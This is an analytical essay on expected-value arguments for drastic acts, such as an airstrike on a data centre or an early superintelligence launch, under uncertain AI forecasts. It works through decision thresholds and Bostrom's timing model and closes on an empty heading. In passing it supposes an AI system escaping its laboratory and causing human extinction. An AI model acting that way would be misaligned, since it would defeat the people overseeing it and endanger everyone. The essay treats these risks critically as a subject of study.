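# When expected-value arguments justify drastic action under uncertain forecasts of transformative change

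## What does it mean to justify a drastic act by its expected value?

Someone who makes an expected-value argument justifies an act by its average result. They list the possible outcomes, judge how likely each one is, and give the likelier ones more weight. Engineers reason this way about flood walls. Some people who believe a new technology is about to transform the world use the same reasoning to defend acts they would otherwise call reckless, illegal or wrong, such as bombing a computing centre or releasing a powerful machine before anyone has finished testing it. Most current examples concern artificial intelligence (AI), but the reasoning would be the same for any technology with stakes that high.

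In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, a credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Expected value is the average of an act's possible gains, each weighted by its probability, and expected loss is the same average for its possible losses.

Suppose a homeowner has a $300,000 house and thinks the probability that it will burn down this year is 0.002. Without insurance, the expected loss is 0.002 × $300,000, or $600. Full cover costs $700 whether or not there is a fire, so insuring has the higher expected loss in dollars. Most people would still buy the policy, and sensibly, because losing a home is worse than losing a dollar 300,000 separate times. If the homeowner considers the fire as bad as $600,000 of small losses, the expected loss without cover rises to $1,200, which is more than the policy costs. The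 losses in an expected-value calculation therefore have to measure how bad an outcome is, and money is only a rough guide to that. A year without a fire doesn't show that buying the policy was a mistake, since the homeowner could not have known in advance.

### Forecasts of upheaval and drastic acts

Transformative change means change at least as large as the industrial revolution, here caused by a technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces the AI version of this definition to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy. Forecasters often define it by something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

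An imminence forecast is the claim that such a change will arrive soon enough to bear on decisions made now. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI laboratories, expect human-level AI within one to four years. The review also shows that forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. An argument for a drastic act therefore needs a forecast of the particular event that would cause the harm. Someone who fears that a system will escape from its laboratory needs to know when that system will exist, which may be years before it has a visible effect on the economy.

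Ordinary precautions are the tests, laws, moral rules and prudent habits that people follow when they do not expect an upheaval. A drastic act overrides them and does serious, hard-to-reverse harm if the forecast is wrong. People have proposed such acts both to halt AI and to hasten it. In a TIME op-ed, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) urged governments to close all the large computer clusters that train AI, agree to a moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The nearest thing to a worked-out case for haste is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Bostrom (2026) finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people now alive.

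The air strike meets every part of the definition of a drastic act. If the data centre was harmless, the attackers have killed people for nothing and perhaps started a war. They cannot undo either, and they have broken the rule against attacking a country that has not attacked anyone. Releasing a machine without its safety tests is similar, since nobody can be sure of recalling it.

Whether the strike breaks a normal rule is debatable. In a discussion of the op-ed on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, one reader called the strike a normal tool of international relations and compared it with treaties that ban chemical weapons. Another replied that bombing a country that never joined the treaty does not enforce any agreement. A third added that states have seldom used force over breaches of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that their legal grounds were doubtful when they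 did. The objectors have the stronger argument, because the op-ed does refer to a country outside the agreement. A ban alone need not be drastic in this way. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls for a prohibition that governments could enact by statute and treaty.

Each camp regards the other's idea of caution as the deadly option. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post against pausing AI, replies that everyone dies if no one builds it. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, quotes the same reversal from Bostrom with dismay. The argument for the reversal is that ageing and disease will kill everyone now living unless a superintelligence,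 meaning an AI far more capable than any human, finds the cures.

### The private version

Individuals make the same argument about their own lives. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left. According to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, left because she feared she might not live to graduate. Pujol (2026) recalls in *Je n’épargne pas pour ma retraite* that Elon Musk also told people in January not to worry about retirement, but because his forecast was hopeful.

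The private version of the argument is weaker than the public one because Soares does nothing to prevent extinction by not saving for retirement. If he is right, he gains only some extra money to spend in the meantime, and if he is wrong, he has less in old age. The vast stakes of the forecast don't affect the calculation, because they are the same whether he saves or not. In a reply to *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026), the LessWrong user Ustice argued that a person who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, in which a whole life lies ahead.

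### The argument step by step

Stated in full, the public argument has five premises.

1. The forecast is probably right: transformative change is near, and it will bring a great loss unless someone acts.
2. The stakes are vast, so that the threatened loss dwarfs the cost of the act.
3. The act would help, by preventing a good part of that loss.
4. No milder act would do as well.
5. One should choose the act with the lowest expected loss.

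These are supposed to imply that one should perform the drastic act. Someone who wants to halt AI counts human extinction as the threatened loss, while someone who wants to speed it up counts the deaths that a delay would allow and treats the safeguards as the obstacle.

An expected-value argument multiplies the probability of the forecast by the size of the stakes, so large enough stakes can make up for a low probability. *How much should we value life?* (2021) applies this to everyday risk. It supposes a 10% chance of living for 100,000 years thanks to future technology, which gives an expected lifespan of 10,000 years. By the essay's figures, the risk of dying in a car costs someone with an ordinary lifespan about $250 a year. With the longer expected lifespan, it costs about $25,000 a year, and driving is probably no longer worth it. One speculative number outweighs everything else the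 driver knows about cars. The forecast here also leads to more caution, whereas Soares's led to less.

A large expected loss does not by itself show which act is justified. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader argued that the whole dispute was about probabilities, since nearly everyone would find Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were about 1% and support them if it were 50% or more. Another objected that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, which would be enough to justify several decades of safety research. The multiplication is right, but the second reader used it to support research, which is much less drastic than an air strike.

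An expected-value argument for a drastic act needs an estimate of the act's effectiveness, meaning the share of the threatened loss it would prevent if the forecast is right. Forecasts rarely include this estimate. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given course of action would change that chance. A strike might end a dangerous project, or it might lead the project to continue in secret and provoke other countries into starting their own.

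The drastic act must also have a higher expected value than milder alternatives. A measured step gives part of the protection, but requires less sacrifice and is easier to reverse. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) describes a recent candidate, a September call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly.

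Advocates of speed tend to deny that slowing down is a mild option. wolajacy argues that a pause would scare off investors and that progress would be hard to restart, so the present may be the best chance anyone gets. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, deny that the choice is between building such AI now and never building it. They think never building it would be a tragedy, but they want time to do it properly. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people who stopped would be unlikely to wait an extremely long time before starting again, given how much they stood to gain. This is a factual disagreement about investment and institutions, and much of the case for haste depends on it.

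People often apply the last premise, that one should minimise expected loss, by arguing that preparing too little does far more harm than preparing too much. Grace calls the stakes of over-regulating AI minuscule beside those of under-regulating it. Sarma and colleagues point out that if governments prepare in the 2020s and transformative AI arrives only in 2050, they will still have the testing facilities and trained staff. They also note that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, that bad rules can entrench large firms, and that nobody can count the inventions that regulation prevented. The review warns that this asymmetry, pushed to an extreme, can justify almost any amount of precaution. The argument is most convincing for measures that remain partly useful if the forecast is wrong. A drastic act, by definition, does serious harm if the forecast is wrong,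 so its defenders cannot rely on the asymmetry without first quantifying that harm.

### The worked case

A small example with invented numbers makes the argument easier to test. The units measure how bad an outcome is, as in the homeowner's second calculation. If the forecast is right, the threatened loss is 1,000; if it is wrong, the threatened loss is 0. There are three options:

- Carrying on as before costs nothing and prevents nothing.
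- The measured step costs 10 and has an effectiveness of 0.3.
- The drastic act costs 100 and has an effectiveness of 0.5.

Each act's cost is the same whether or not the forecast is right, like an insurance premium. If the forecast is right, the total loss is that cost plus the part of the 1,000 that the act fails to prevent. This is 10 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 710 for the measured step and 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 600 for the drastic act. If the forecast is wrong, the total loss is only the cost, which is 10 for the measured step and 100 for the drastic act.

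| Act | Loss if the forecast is right | Loss if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carry on | 1,000 | 0 |
| Measured step | 710 | 10 |
| Drastic act | 600 | 100 |

An act's expected loss is the sum of the losses in its row, each multiplied by the credence that goes with it. With a credence of 0.8 in the forecast, the expected loss is 800 for carrying on, 570 for the measured step (0.8 × 710 + 0.2 × 10) and 500 for the drastic act (0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 100). The drastic act has the lowest expected loss, as its advocates say.

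Treating the harm as fixed suits the air strike fairly well, because the strike kills people whether or not the forecast is true. It suits skipping safety tests less well, because an untested machine does most of its harm if it is as powerful as forecast. Someone using this table to argue for haste would therefore probably have to enter a figure worse than 600.

The claim that no milder act would do as well is ambiguous. If "as well" means "prevents as much of the loss", the claim is true here at any credence, since 0.5 is more than 0.3. But the conclusion requires that no milder act has as low an expected loss, and that depends on the forecast. With a credence of 0.1, the expected losses are 100, 80 and 150, so the drastic act is the worst of the three choices, even though it still prevents more than the measured step if the danger is real.

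## How sure must the forecast be before a drastic act pays?

In the worked case, the drastic act has the lowest expected loss of the three options at a credence of 0.8 and the highest at 0.1. Its ranking changes between those values. The threshold credence is the point at which one act's expected loss falls below another's, and we can calculate it with a few lines of algebra.

Let p be the credence in the forecast, L the threatened loss, e the act's effectiveness and C its cost. Carrying on has an expected loss of pL. Acting costs C either way and leaves (1 − e)L of the loss if the forecast is right, so its expected loss is C + p(1 − e)L. Acting is better when

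C + p(1 − e)L < pL.

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL. In words, the act must cost less than the loss it prevents on average. Dividing by eL gives the threshold:

p > C/(eL).

The threshold is 100/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.20, for the drastic act and 10/(0.3 × 1,000), or about 0.033, for the measured step. Someone who gives the forecast a probability of 0.05 should take the measured step. An act's threshold doubles if its cost doubles or its effectiveness halves.

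### Comparison with the best milder act

The threshold of 0.20 is too low because it comes from comparing the drastic act only with carrying on. At a credence of 0.3, the drastic act has an expected loss of 250, compared with 300 for carrying on, but the measured step has an expected loss of only 220.

The choice between the measured step and the drastic act depends on the drastic act's extra cost and extra effectiveness. It costs 90 more and prevents a further 0.2 of the loss, so it is better only when p is above 90/(0.2 × 1,000), or 0.45. Carrying on is best when p is below 0.033, the measured step is best between 0.033 and 0.45, and the drastic act is best above 0.45. When p is between 0.20 and 0.45, an advocate can truthfully say that the drastic act is better than carrying on, but the measured step is better than both.

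Just above a threshold, the choice makes little difference to the expected loss. At a credence of 0.5, that loss is 350 for the drastic act and 360 for the measured step.

Doctors have a similar problem when they can test a patient before deciding on treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds, one between withholding treatment and testing, and one between testing and treating immediately. A doctor who compared only treatment with no treatment would treat some patients who should be tested first.

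### When no credence is high enough

If the drastic act's effectiveness is 0.05 instead of 0.5, its threshold rises to 100/(0.05 × 1,000) = 2. Credence can't be higher than 1, so no forecast justifies the act. Even someone certain of the danger would lose 1,050 by acting and 1,000 by carrying on, because the act adds 100 to the loss and prevents at most 50.

A much smaller change can also reverse the result. At a credence of 0.8, the drastic act beats the measured step only if its effectiveness is above about 0.41. An advocate could be right about the danger and the stakes and still choose the wrong act by assuming it would prevent half the loss when it would prevent 40%.

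Strength of belief is thus only one of four quantities in the formula. The LessWrong reader who thought the dispute over Yudkowsky's proposals was all about probabilities took the other three for granted. Since ordinary forecasts leave out effectiveness, Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how the expected date would move under a different investment or diplomatic policy. Effectiveness can be calculated from two answers of that kind. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.8 when nobody acts, a strike that lowers it to 0.4 has an effectiveness of 0.5, while a strike that lowers it to 0.76 has an effectiveness of 0.05.

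Effectiveness is easy to overestimate when an act must succeed at several steps in a row. An air strike on a data centre might have to hit the right building, destroy the machines, stop the project from resuming in secret, and leave no rival able to finish the same work. Suppose the strike prevents the whole loss if all four steps succeed and none of it otherwise. The table shows the result for different chances of success at each step, with the cost still at 100.

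| Chance that each step succeeds | Effectiveness | Beats carrying on above | Beats the measured step above |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.42 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | never | never |

Lowering the probability of each step from 0.9 to 0.7, a difference well within honest disagreement, turns a strong case into a hopeless one. The harm does not shrink with the act's effectiveness, because the people in the building die whether or not the later steps succeed.

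Multiplying chances like this can also make an act look worse than it is. Each figure has to be the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. For example, a government that can find the right building can probably destroy it too. The table also gives no value to a delay, though a delay might leave time for something better. The measured step should be assessed the same way, because a negotiated slowdown also depends on several parties keeping their word.

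### The Learned Hand rule

Judges use a version of the threshold formula to decide whether someone took enough care. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals court ruling on a barge that sank in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break loose, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precautions is liable if B is less than P times L. Dividing by L gives P > B/L, which is the threshold formula for a precaution that always works.

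Hand's formula has no symbol for effectiveness, but he considered it in his reasoning. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours when a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines badly. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller holed it. Hand found that the attendant could not have prevented the collision, because the men handling the lines would have ignored him. But if he had been aboard, he would have found the leak, and two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep the barge afloat. His presence would therefore have had an effectiveness of about 0 against the collision and about 1 against the sinking. The court made the barge's owner bear a third of the damage from the sinking and none of the damage from the collision.

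Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, say explicitly that the right-hand side should be the change in the accident's probability multiplied by the loss. In their example, an accident has a probability of 0.1 and would cost $1,000, so the expected loss is $100. One party could prevent it entirely for $60, and the other could halve its probability for $40. The $60 is worth spending if no precautions are in place, but not if the other party has already spent the $40, because the remaining expected loss is then only $50.

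The worked case treats the measured step and the drastic act as alternatives, which is realistic if the measured step is a negotiated slowdown and the drastic act is an air strike on a party to the negotiations. If people can do both, Feldman and Kim's reasoning applies. With the measured step already in place, a loss of 700 remains. If the drastic act would halve that loss, it prevents 350 at most, and its threshold rises from 0.20 to 100/350, or about 0.29.

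The Hand rule supports drastic acts less strongly than the algebra seems to. It sometimes requires people to take a precaution at their own expense, as the barge's owner would have paid for the attendant, but it doesn't permit anyone to sink a neighbour's barge because it might break loose. Most of the harm from an air strike falls on other people, so its defenders need a further argument for imposing that harm.

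### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is acting on a forecast that proves wrong, and a miss is failing to act on one that proves right. A court faces the same two errors when it convicts an innocent person or acquits a guilty one. Justice Harlan argued in the U.S. Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970) that the standard of proof should reflect how bad each error is compared with the other. In a civil suit over money, the two errors are about equally serious, so the court only has to decide which account is more probable. Convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one, so a criminal court requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

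Winship concerned a 12-year-old boy charged with stealing $112 from a pocketbook. The trial judge thought the boy had more likely than not done it, but was not convinced beyond a reasonable doubt, so the verdict depended on which standard of proof applied.

The legal scholar John Kaplan put this reasoning into a formula in 1968. The worse it is to acquit a guilty person compared with convicting an innocent one, the lower the standard of proof should be (Koppl 2018, *Comment on Laudan*). If F is the harm of a false alarm and M the harm of a miss, the threshold is F/(F + M). The threshold is 91% if a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, and 9% if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm (Jellema 2025, *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*).

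Kaplan's formula gives a threshold of about 0.09 for the worked case, instead of the correct 0.20, if one puts in 100 for the false alarm and 1,000 for the miss. Those inputs would be right only if acting on a true forecast left no loss, but it still leaves a loss of 600. A miss therefore adds only 1,000 − 600 = 400 to the loss from acting, and 100/(100 + 400) gives the correct 0.20. Anyone who weighs the whole catastrophe against the loss from a false alarm wrongly assumes that acting would prevent all of it.

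Jellema attributes the correction to Laurence Tribe, whose 1971 version of the formula includes all four outcomes. Unlike C/(eL), Tribe's version also covers acts whose downside depends on whether the forecast is right, such as releasing an untested machine. The correction can be large. Jellema cites several proposals that all treat a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal, but their standards of proof range from 55% to 95% because they value correct verdicts differently.

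Jellema himself writes about detaining repeat violent offenders for what they might do next, which also does serious harm on the basis of a forecast. His first estimates of the harms involved give a threshold of about 10%. He rejects this as far too low, decides that he had underrated the harm of needless detention, and arrives at about 50%. Adjusting the inputs to reach an acceptable answer is reasonable when people are surer of the answer than of the inputs, as they may be about detention, but they have little reason to be sure of either when the technology is unprecedented.

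People also disagree widely about how bad each kind of mistake is. Jellema describes a survey of psychiatrists and former mental patients about the use of restraints in hospitals. The median psychiatrist thought one failure to restrain a dangerous patient was as bad as seven needless restraints, while the median former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures. Under Kaplan's formula, these judgments give thresholds for restraint of 12.5% and about 99%, and better forecasting would not close that gap.

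A false alarm might do as much harm as a miss, for example if an air strike set off a nuclear war. In the worked case, the drastic act would then cause a loss of 1,000 whether or not the forecast was right. Its threshold would be 1,000/(0.5 × 1,000), or 2, and since credence can't exceed 1, no credence would justify the act. Even an act certain to prevent the whole loss would only be as good as carrying on, and only for someone certain of the forecast.

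Kaplan's formula gives a threshold of 50% when the act's harm equals the loss it is meant to prevent. This assumes that the act does harm only if the forecast is wrong and prevents the entire loss if the forecast is right. Suppose the harm and the loss are both 1,000. If the act still does harm only when the forecast is wrong but prevents just half the loss, the threshold is 1,000/(1,000 + 500), or about 67%.

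### Inductive risk

A forecaster who announces that an upheaval is coming, without giving a probability, has already applied some threshold. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is true of all science. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before they set off the first atomic bomb, for the hypothesis that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

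Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. *Inductive Risk*, an overview of the debate, counts it among the strongest objections to the ideal of a science free of moral and practical values. The standard reply is that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct, which again requires judging that the evidence is good enough.

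His answer shows that estimating a probability takes judgment, but it doesn't show that the forecaster should let the stakes influence the estimate. There is a good reason not to when the decision is about a drastic act, because the stakes may then be counted twice. Suppose a forecaster with a credence of 0.3 announces that the upheaval is coming, because it would be terrible if people ignored it. A minister takes this to mean 0.9, then factors in the size of the disaster and orders the drastic act. The measured step would have been better at the forecaster's actual credence.

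Koppl raises a related worry about the philosopher Larry Laudan's proposal to convict serial felons when the jury is about 70% sure of guilt. The defendant's record would both lower the standard of proof and make the jury more suspicious from the start. A jury that begins 80% sure may have to convict even when the trial evidence points mildly towards innocence. Likewise, someone who begins nearly convinced that an upheaval is imminent, and who needs only a low credence to act, could go ahead despite contrary evidence. The arithmetic would be correct, so the decision would depend on whether the initial belief was sound.

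### Ninety per cent and ten per cent

Confidence of 90% in the forecast is not always enough to justify a drastic act. It is too low for the act with an effectiveness of 0.05, and just below the 91% threshold that Kaplan's formula gives when a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. In the worked case, the measured step is better even for someone certain of the forecast if the drastic act prevents less than 39% of the loss.

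A 10% probability can be enough to justify drastic action. The homeowner with the $300,000 house bought insurance against a fire that had a 0.2% probability. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example that assigns 5 units of harm to a needless intervention, 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a treated disease and 0 to leaving a healthy patient alone. With those figures, intervening is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 5/85, or about 6%.

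Even a 10% credence can justify a drastic act. If the threatened loss in the worked case is 10,000 and nothing else changes, the drastic act has a lower expected loss than carrying on when the credence is above 2%, and a lower expected loss than the measured step when it is above 4.5%. At 10%, the expected losses are 1,000 for carrying on, 710 for the measured step and 600 for the drastic act.

Higher stakes do not justify every drastic act, however. With a threatened loss of 10,000, the drastic act with an effectiveness of 0.05 beats doing nothing at any credence above 0.20. But the measured step prevents six times as much of the loss for a tenth of the cost, so it remains the better choice at every credence, however large the stakes.

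## What do the published calculations recommend?

The worked case uses invented numbers, but philosophers and economists have made the same kind of calculation with figures meant to describe AI. Their recommendations range from never building a superintelligence to launching one despite a 50% chance of extinction. They disagree about whose lives to count, how much extra wealth is worth, and what will happen to people if nobody builds one.

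### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. The average person alive today has about 40 years left without superintelligence. Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine would stop people from ageing, so they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do, about 0.07% a year. The average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

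If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. Launching is better than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, each year of it would count double, and the two limits would rise to 98.6% and 67%.

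The 97% comes from assuming that people will die even without a launch, after 40 years on average. Each of them would therefore lose 40 years if a launch failed and gain 1,360 if it succeeded. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette, because anyone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

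The calculation also assumes everybody gets the cure. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader asked whether the gamble would still be worthwhile if only billionaires got it. Suppose 1% of people gained the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40. The average would be 53.6 years, and the limit would fall from 97% to about 25%. Even that limit is generous, because the other 99% would be risking their lives without gaining any years.

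### How long to wait

A laboratory could also postpone the launch until the machine is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the risk of extinction by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes at a rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in the risk is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime. The best policy is to launch as soon as the risk is no higher than

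(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the death rate afterwards (0.0007), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch level is 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, it takes only eight months to get there.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
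|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who reprogrammed the model found the misprint, and the formula agrees with the reader.)

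Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 90% a year, even a 95% risk drops to 1% in two years. If it falls by 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that people who want to live as long as possible should accept a 69% chance of extinction. Most of the longest waits occur when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. With no safety progress, waiting doesn't reduce the risk, so the model recommends launching at once if the risk is below 97% and never launching if it is above.

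If the model gives a three-year delay today, it will give a two-year delay next year, because the risk will have fallen and the launch level will not have changed. One reader mistakenly objected that the wait would never end, reasoning that running the model again next year for people who then have 40 years left should give three years again.

### Discounting and the quality of life

Suppose people discount future benefits, valuing each year about 3% less than the one before. Allowing also for the chance of dying, the 40 years are then worth about 18 years of life now, and the 1,400 only about 33. The highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching drops from 97% to 44%. Discounting also lengthens the recommended waits. In Bostrom's tables, someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should launch at once if they don't discount, but wait 29 years if they do.

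A better life after the launch, by contrast, favors launching sooner. If it is twice as good as life today, the same person should again launch at once, even with discounting. When the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life soon. But no improvement is large enough to make an immediate launch best at every level of risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, for example, waiting is better whenever the risk is above about 34%, because a short delay makes people more likely to reach the better life.

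Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year of life less than the one before. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Using health economics estimates of how quickly the value declines, he finds that if the risk of killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, such people should wait 8.4 years before launch instead of 6.7. The risk at launch would still be about 21%.

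### Hurrying, then pausing

Researchers will probably learn more about making a superintelligence safe once they have the system to study. Bostrom therefore assumes modest safety progress until the capability exists, rapid progress just afterwards, and then diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios, the capability is five years away, and the risk from launching it falls by 5% a year until then. The risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. The best pause before deployment is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and five years if it starts at 95%.

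Bostrom then supposes that the decision-maker can also shorten the five years of development. With a starting risk of 50%, the best plan is to get the machine at once and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The launch then comes 3.7 years earlier than with neither the rush nor the pause. With a starting risk of 80%, the best plan no longer includes rushing. He sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning quick development followed by a readiness to slow down before launch.

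This advice depends on the burst of safety progress, which nobody has observed. It also requires a developer to leave an extremely valuable system unused for months or years just after racing to build it. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a pause of 1.3 years would need its competitors' agreement or a government order.

Bostrom also lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, push the work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. Computer chips might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Bostrom gives none of these risks a probability, so they do not affect the delays in his tables. Anyone proposing a measured step would still have to estimate them, because they make the step less effective or add to the harm it does.

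The best length for a pause also depends on how much medicine improves without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine brought death rates down to 1 in 1,400 a year by the time the machine was ready, the best pause in the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. A reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The complaint is fair, because this assumption can make the best pause about five times as long. Bostrom gave no probability in his reply, but he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait and said that it has been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason to pause late rather than early.

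### Existing people and future people

All these models are person-affecting, meaning they count only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal evaluation also counts the value of future lives. Bostrom had earlier become known for impersonal arguments, which support the opposite conclusion. As he now summarises it, *Astronomical Waste* (2003) shows that even very long delays in developing technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

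Suppose a good future would last a billion years, each equally valuable. A delay of ten million years would use up 1% of that future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would raise the future's expected value by at least 1%, so it would be worth a delay of roughly ten million years. From a person-affecting point of view, such a delay is useless because everyone now alive would be long dead when it ended. Haggstrom quotes a stronger claim from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives.

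For the impersonal view, Bostrom cites a model by Binder (2021) that balances the risk from superintelligence against the risk that another catastrophe destroys humanity first. The model recommends waiting until another year of safety research would improve the odds of a good launch by no more than the yearly risk of another catastrophe. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and the risk of another catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the recommended wait is about 29 years, by which time the AI risk is below 1%. For the same AI risk, the person-affecting model recommended waiting eight months.

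Even a small concern for future people lengthens the recommended wait. Another reader of Bostrom's paper reprogrammed the timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. In the case with the eight-month wait, they would wait 11 years instead. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. The sacrifice added at least four years to the wait in every case the reader tested. Life expectancy changes slowly around the best launch date, so existing people lose little from a long delay compared with what they stand to gain.

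Jan Kulveit, commenting on the paper, pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a count of life-years leaves this out. Haggstrom suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. The objection is strong because it applies even if only existing people count.

Bostrom accepts that people have these preferences. He thinks concern for children, which favours waiting, roughly cancels concern for ageing parents, which favours haste. He leaves the wish that the world not end to a separate impersonal analysis, which he has not written. This last reply is his weakest, because a living person's hope that humanity will survive is one of that person's own interests. The reader's test suggests that including this hope could add years to the recommended delay.

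### What the calculation permits

Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of extinction can also represent the share of people killed. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The reader who pointed this out expected almost everyone to find the second option horrible. But for anyone who cares about future generations, the second option is better, because the survivors could repopulate the world.

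Bostrom answered that 97% is only the risk below which a launch would raise life expectancy, and that calling it an acceptable risk would be highly misleading. He also suggested that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the numbers are equal. Both points are reasonable, and they mean that the calculation cannot justify a launch by itself, because it leaves out whether an act is a killing and how unequally it treats people.

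Haggstrom's complaint about consent concerns the same gap. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence, and he is shocked that Bostrom does not mention consent. Bostrom told another critic that one can study how a choice would affect people without settling who ought to make it, just as a doctor can explain the risks of an operation and let the patient decide. But the patient chooses to risk only one life, while a laboratory that launched a superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, many of whom would have refused.

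Haggstrom also fears that policymakers will take the paper literally. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless advice as the mere result of a calculation. Bostrom thinks ethics may be complicated enough that it helps to study one part at a time, and that the person-affecting view may deserve some weight without being the whole truth. He states in the paper that its analysis supports no particular policy on its own, but he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if one ignores future generations. A busy official could therefore easily mistake a partial argument for a recommendation.

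On the person-affecting view, the best time to launch also differs from person to person. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch than the young and comfortable, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would usually favour launching sooner. Critics who want to wait for the sake of future generations are asking people who are dying now to bear much of the harm from delay.

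### How much is extra wealth worth?

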